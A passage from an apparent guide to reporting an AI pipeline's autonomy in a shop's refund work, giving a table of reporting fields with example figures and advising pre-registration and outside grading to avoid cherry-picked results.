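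| Success without help | estimate from the log, or a separate run | about 78%, from the log |
| Interventions | number, kind and effect | 1,200 plans reviewed, with 42 outcomes improved and 6 made worse; 120 rescues, of which 108 ended correctly |
| Human time | minutes per case before and after, and what they include | 10 before and 5 after; 12 and 9 including wrong refunds |
| Scoring | who or what judged success, and known errors | program compares the database with an outcome that two employees agreed beforehand |
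| Level | ladder, who counts as the user, and who assigned the level | L4 on the ladder of user roles; the shop is the user; the manager assigned it |
| Not tested | known gaps | Christmas parcels, organised fraud, a supervisor on an ordinary day |

The shop should record the conditions, the scoring method and its choice of ladder before the trial starts. Otherwise it could try several ladders afterwards and publish only the most impressive result. The manager who assigned the level may also want the project to succeed, so it would be sensible to have somebody outside the shop grade the same pipeline from the log, and to publish both grades if they differ.
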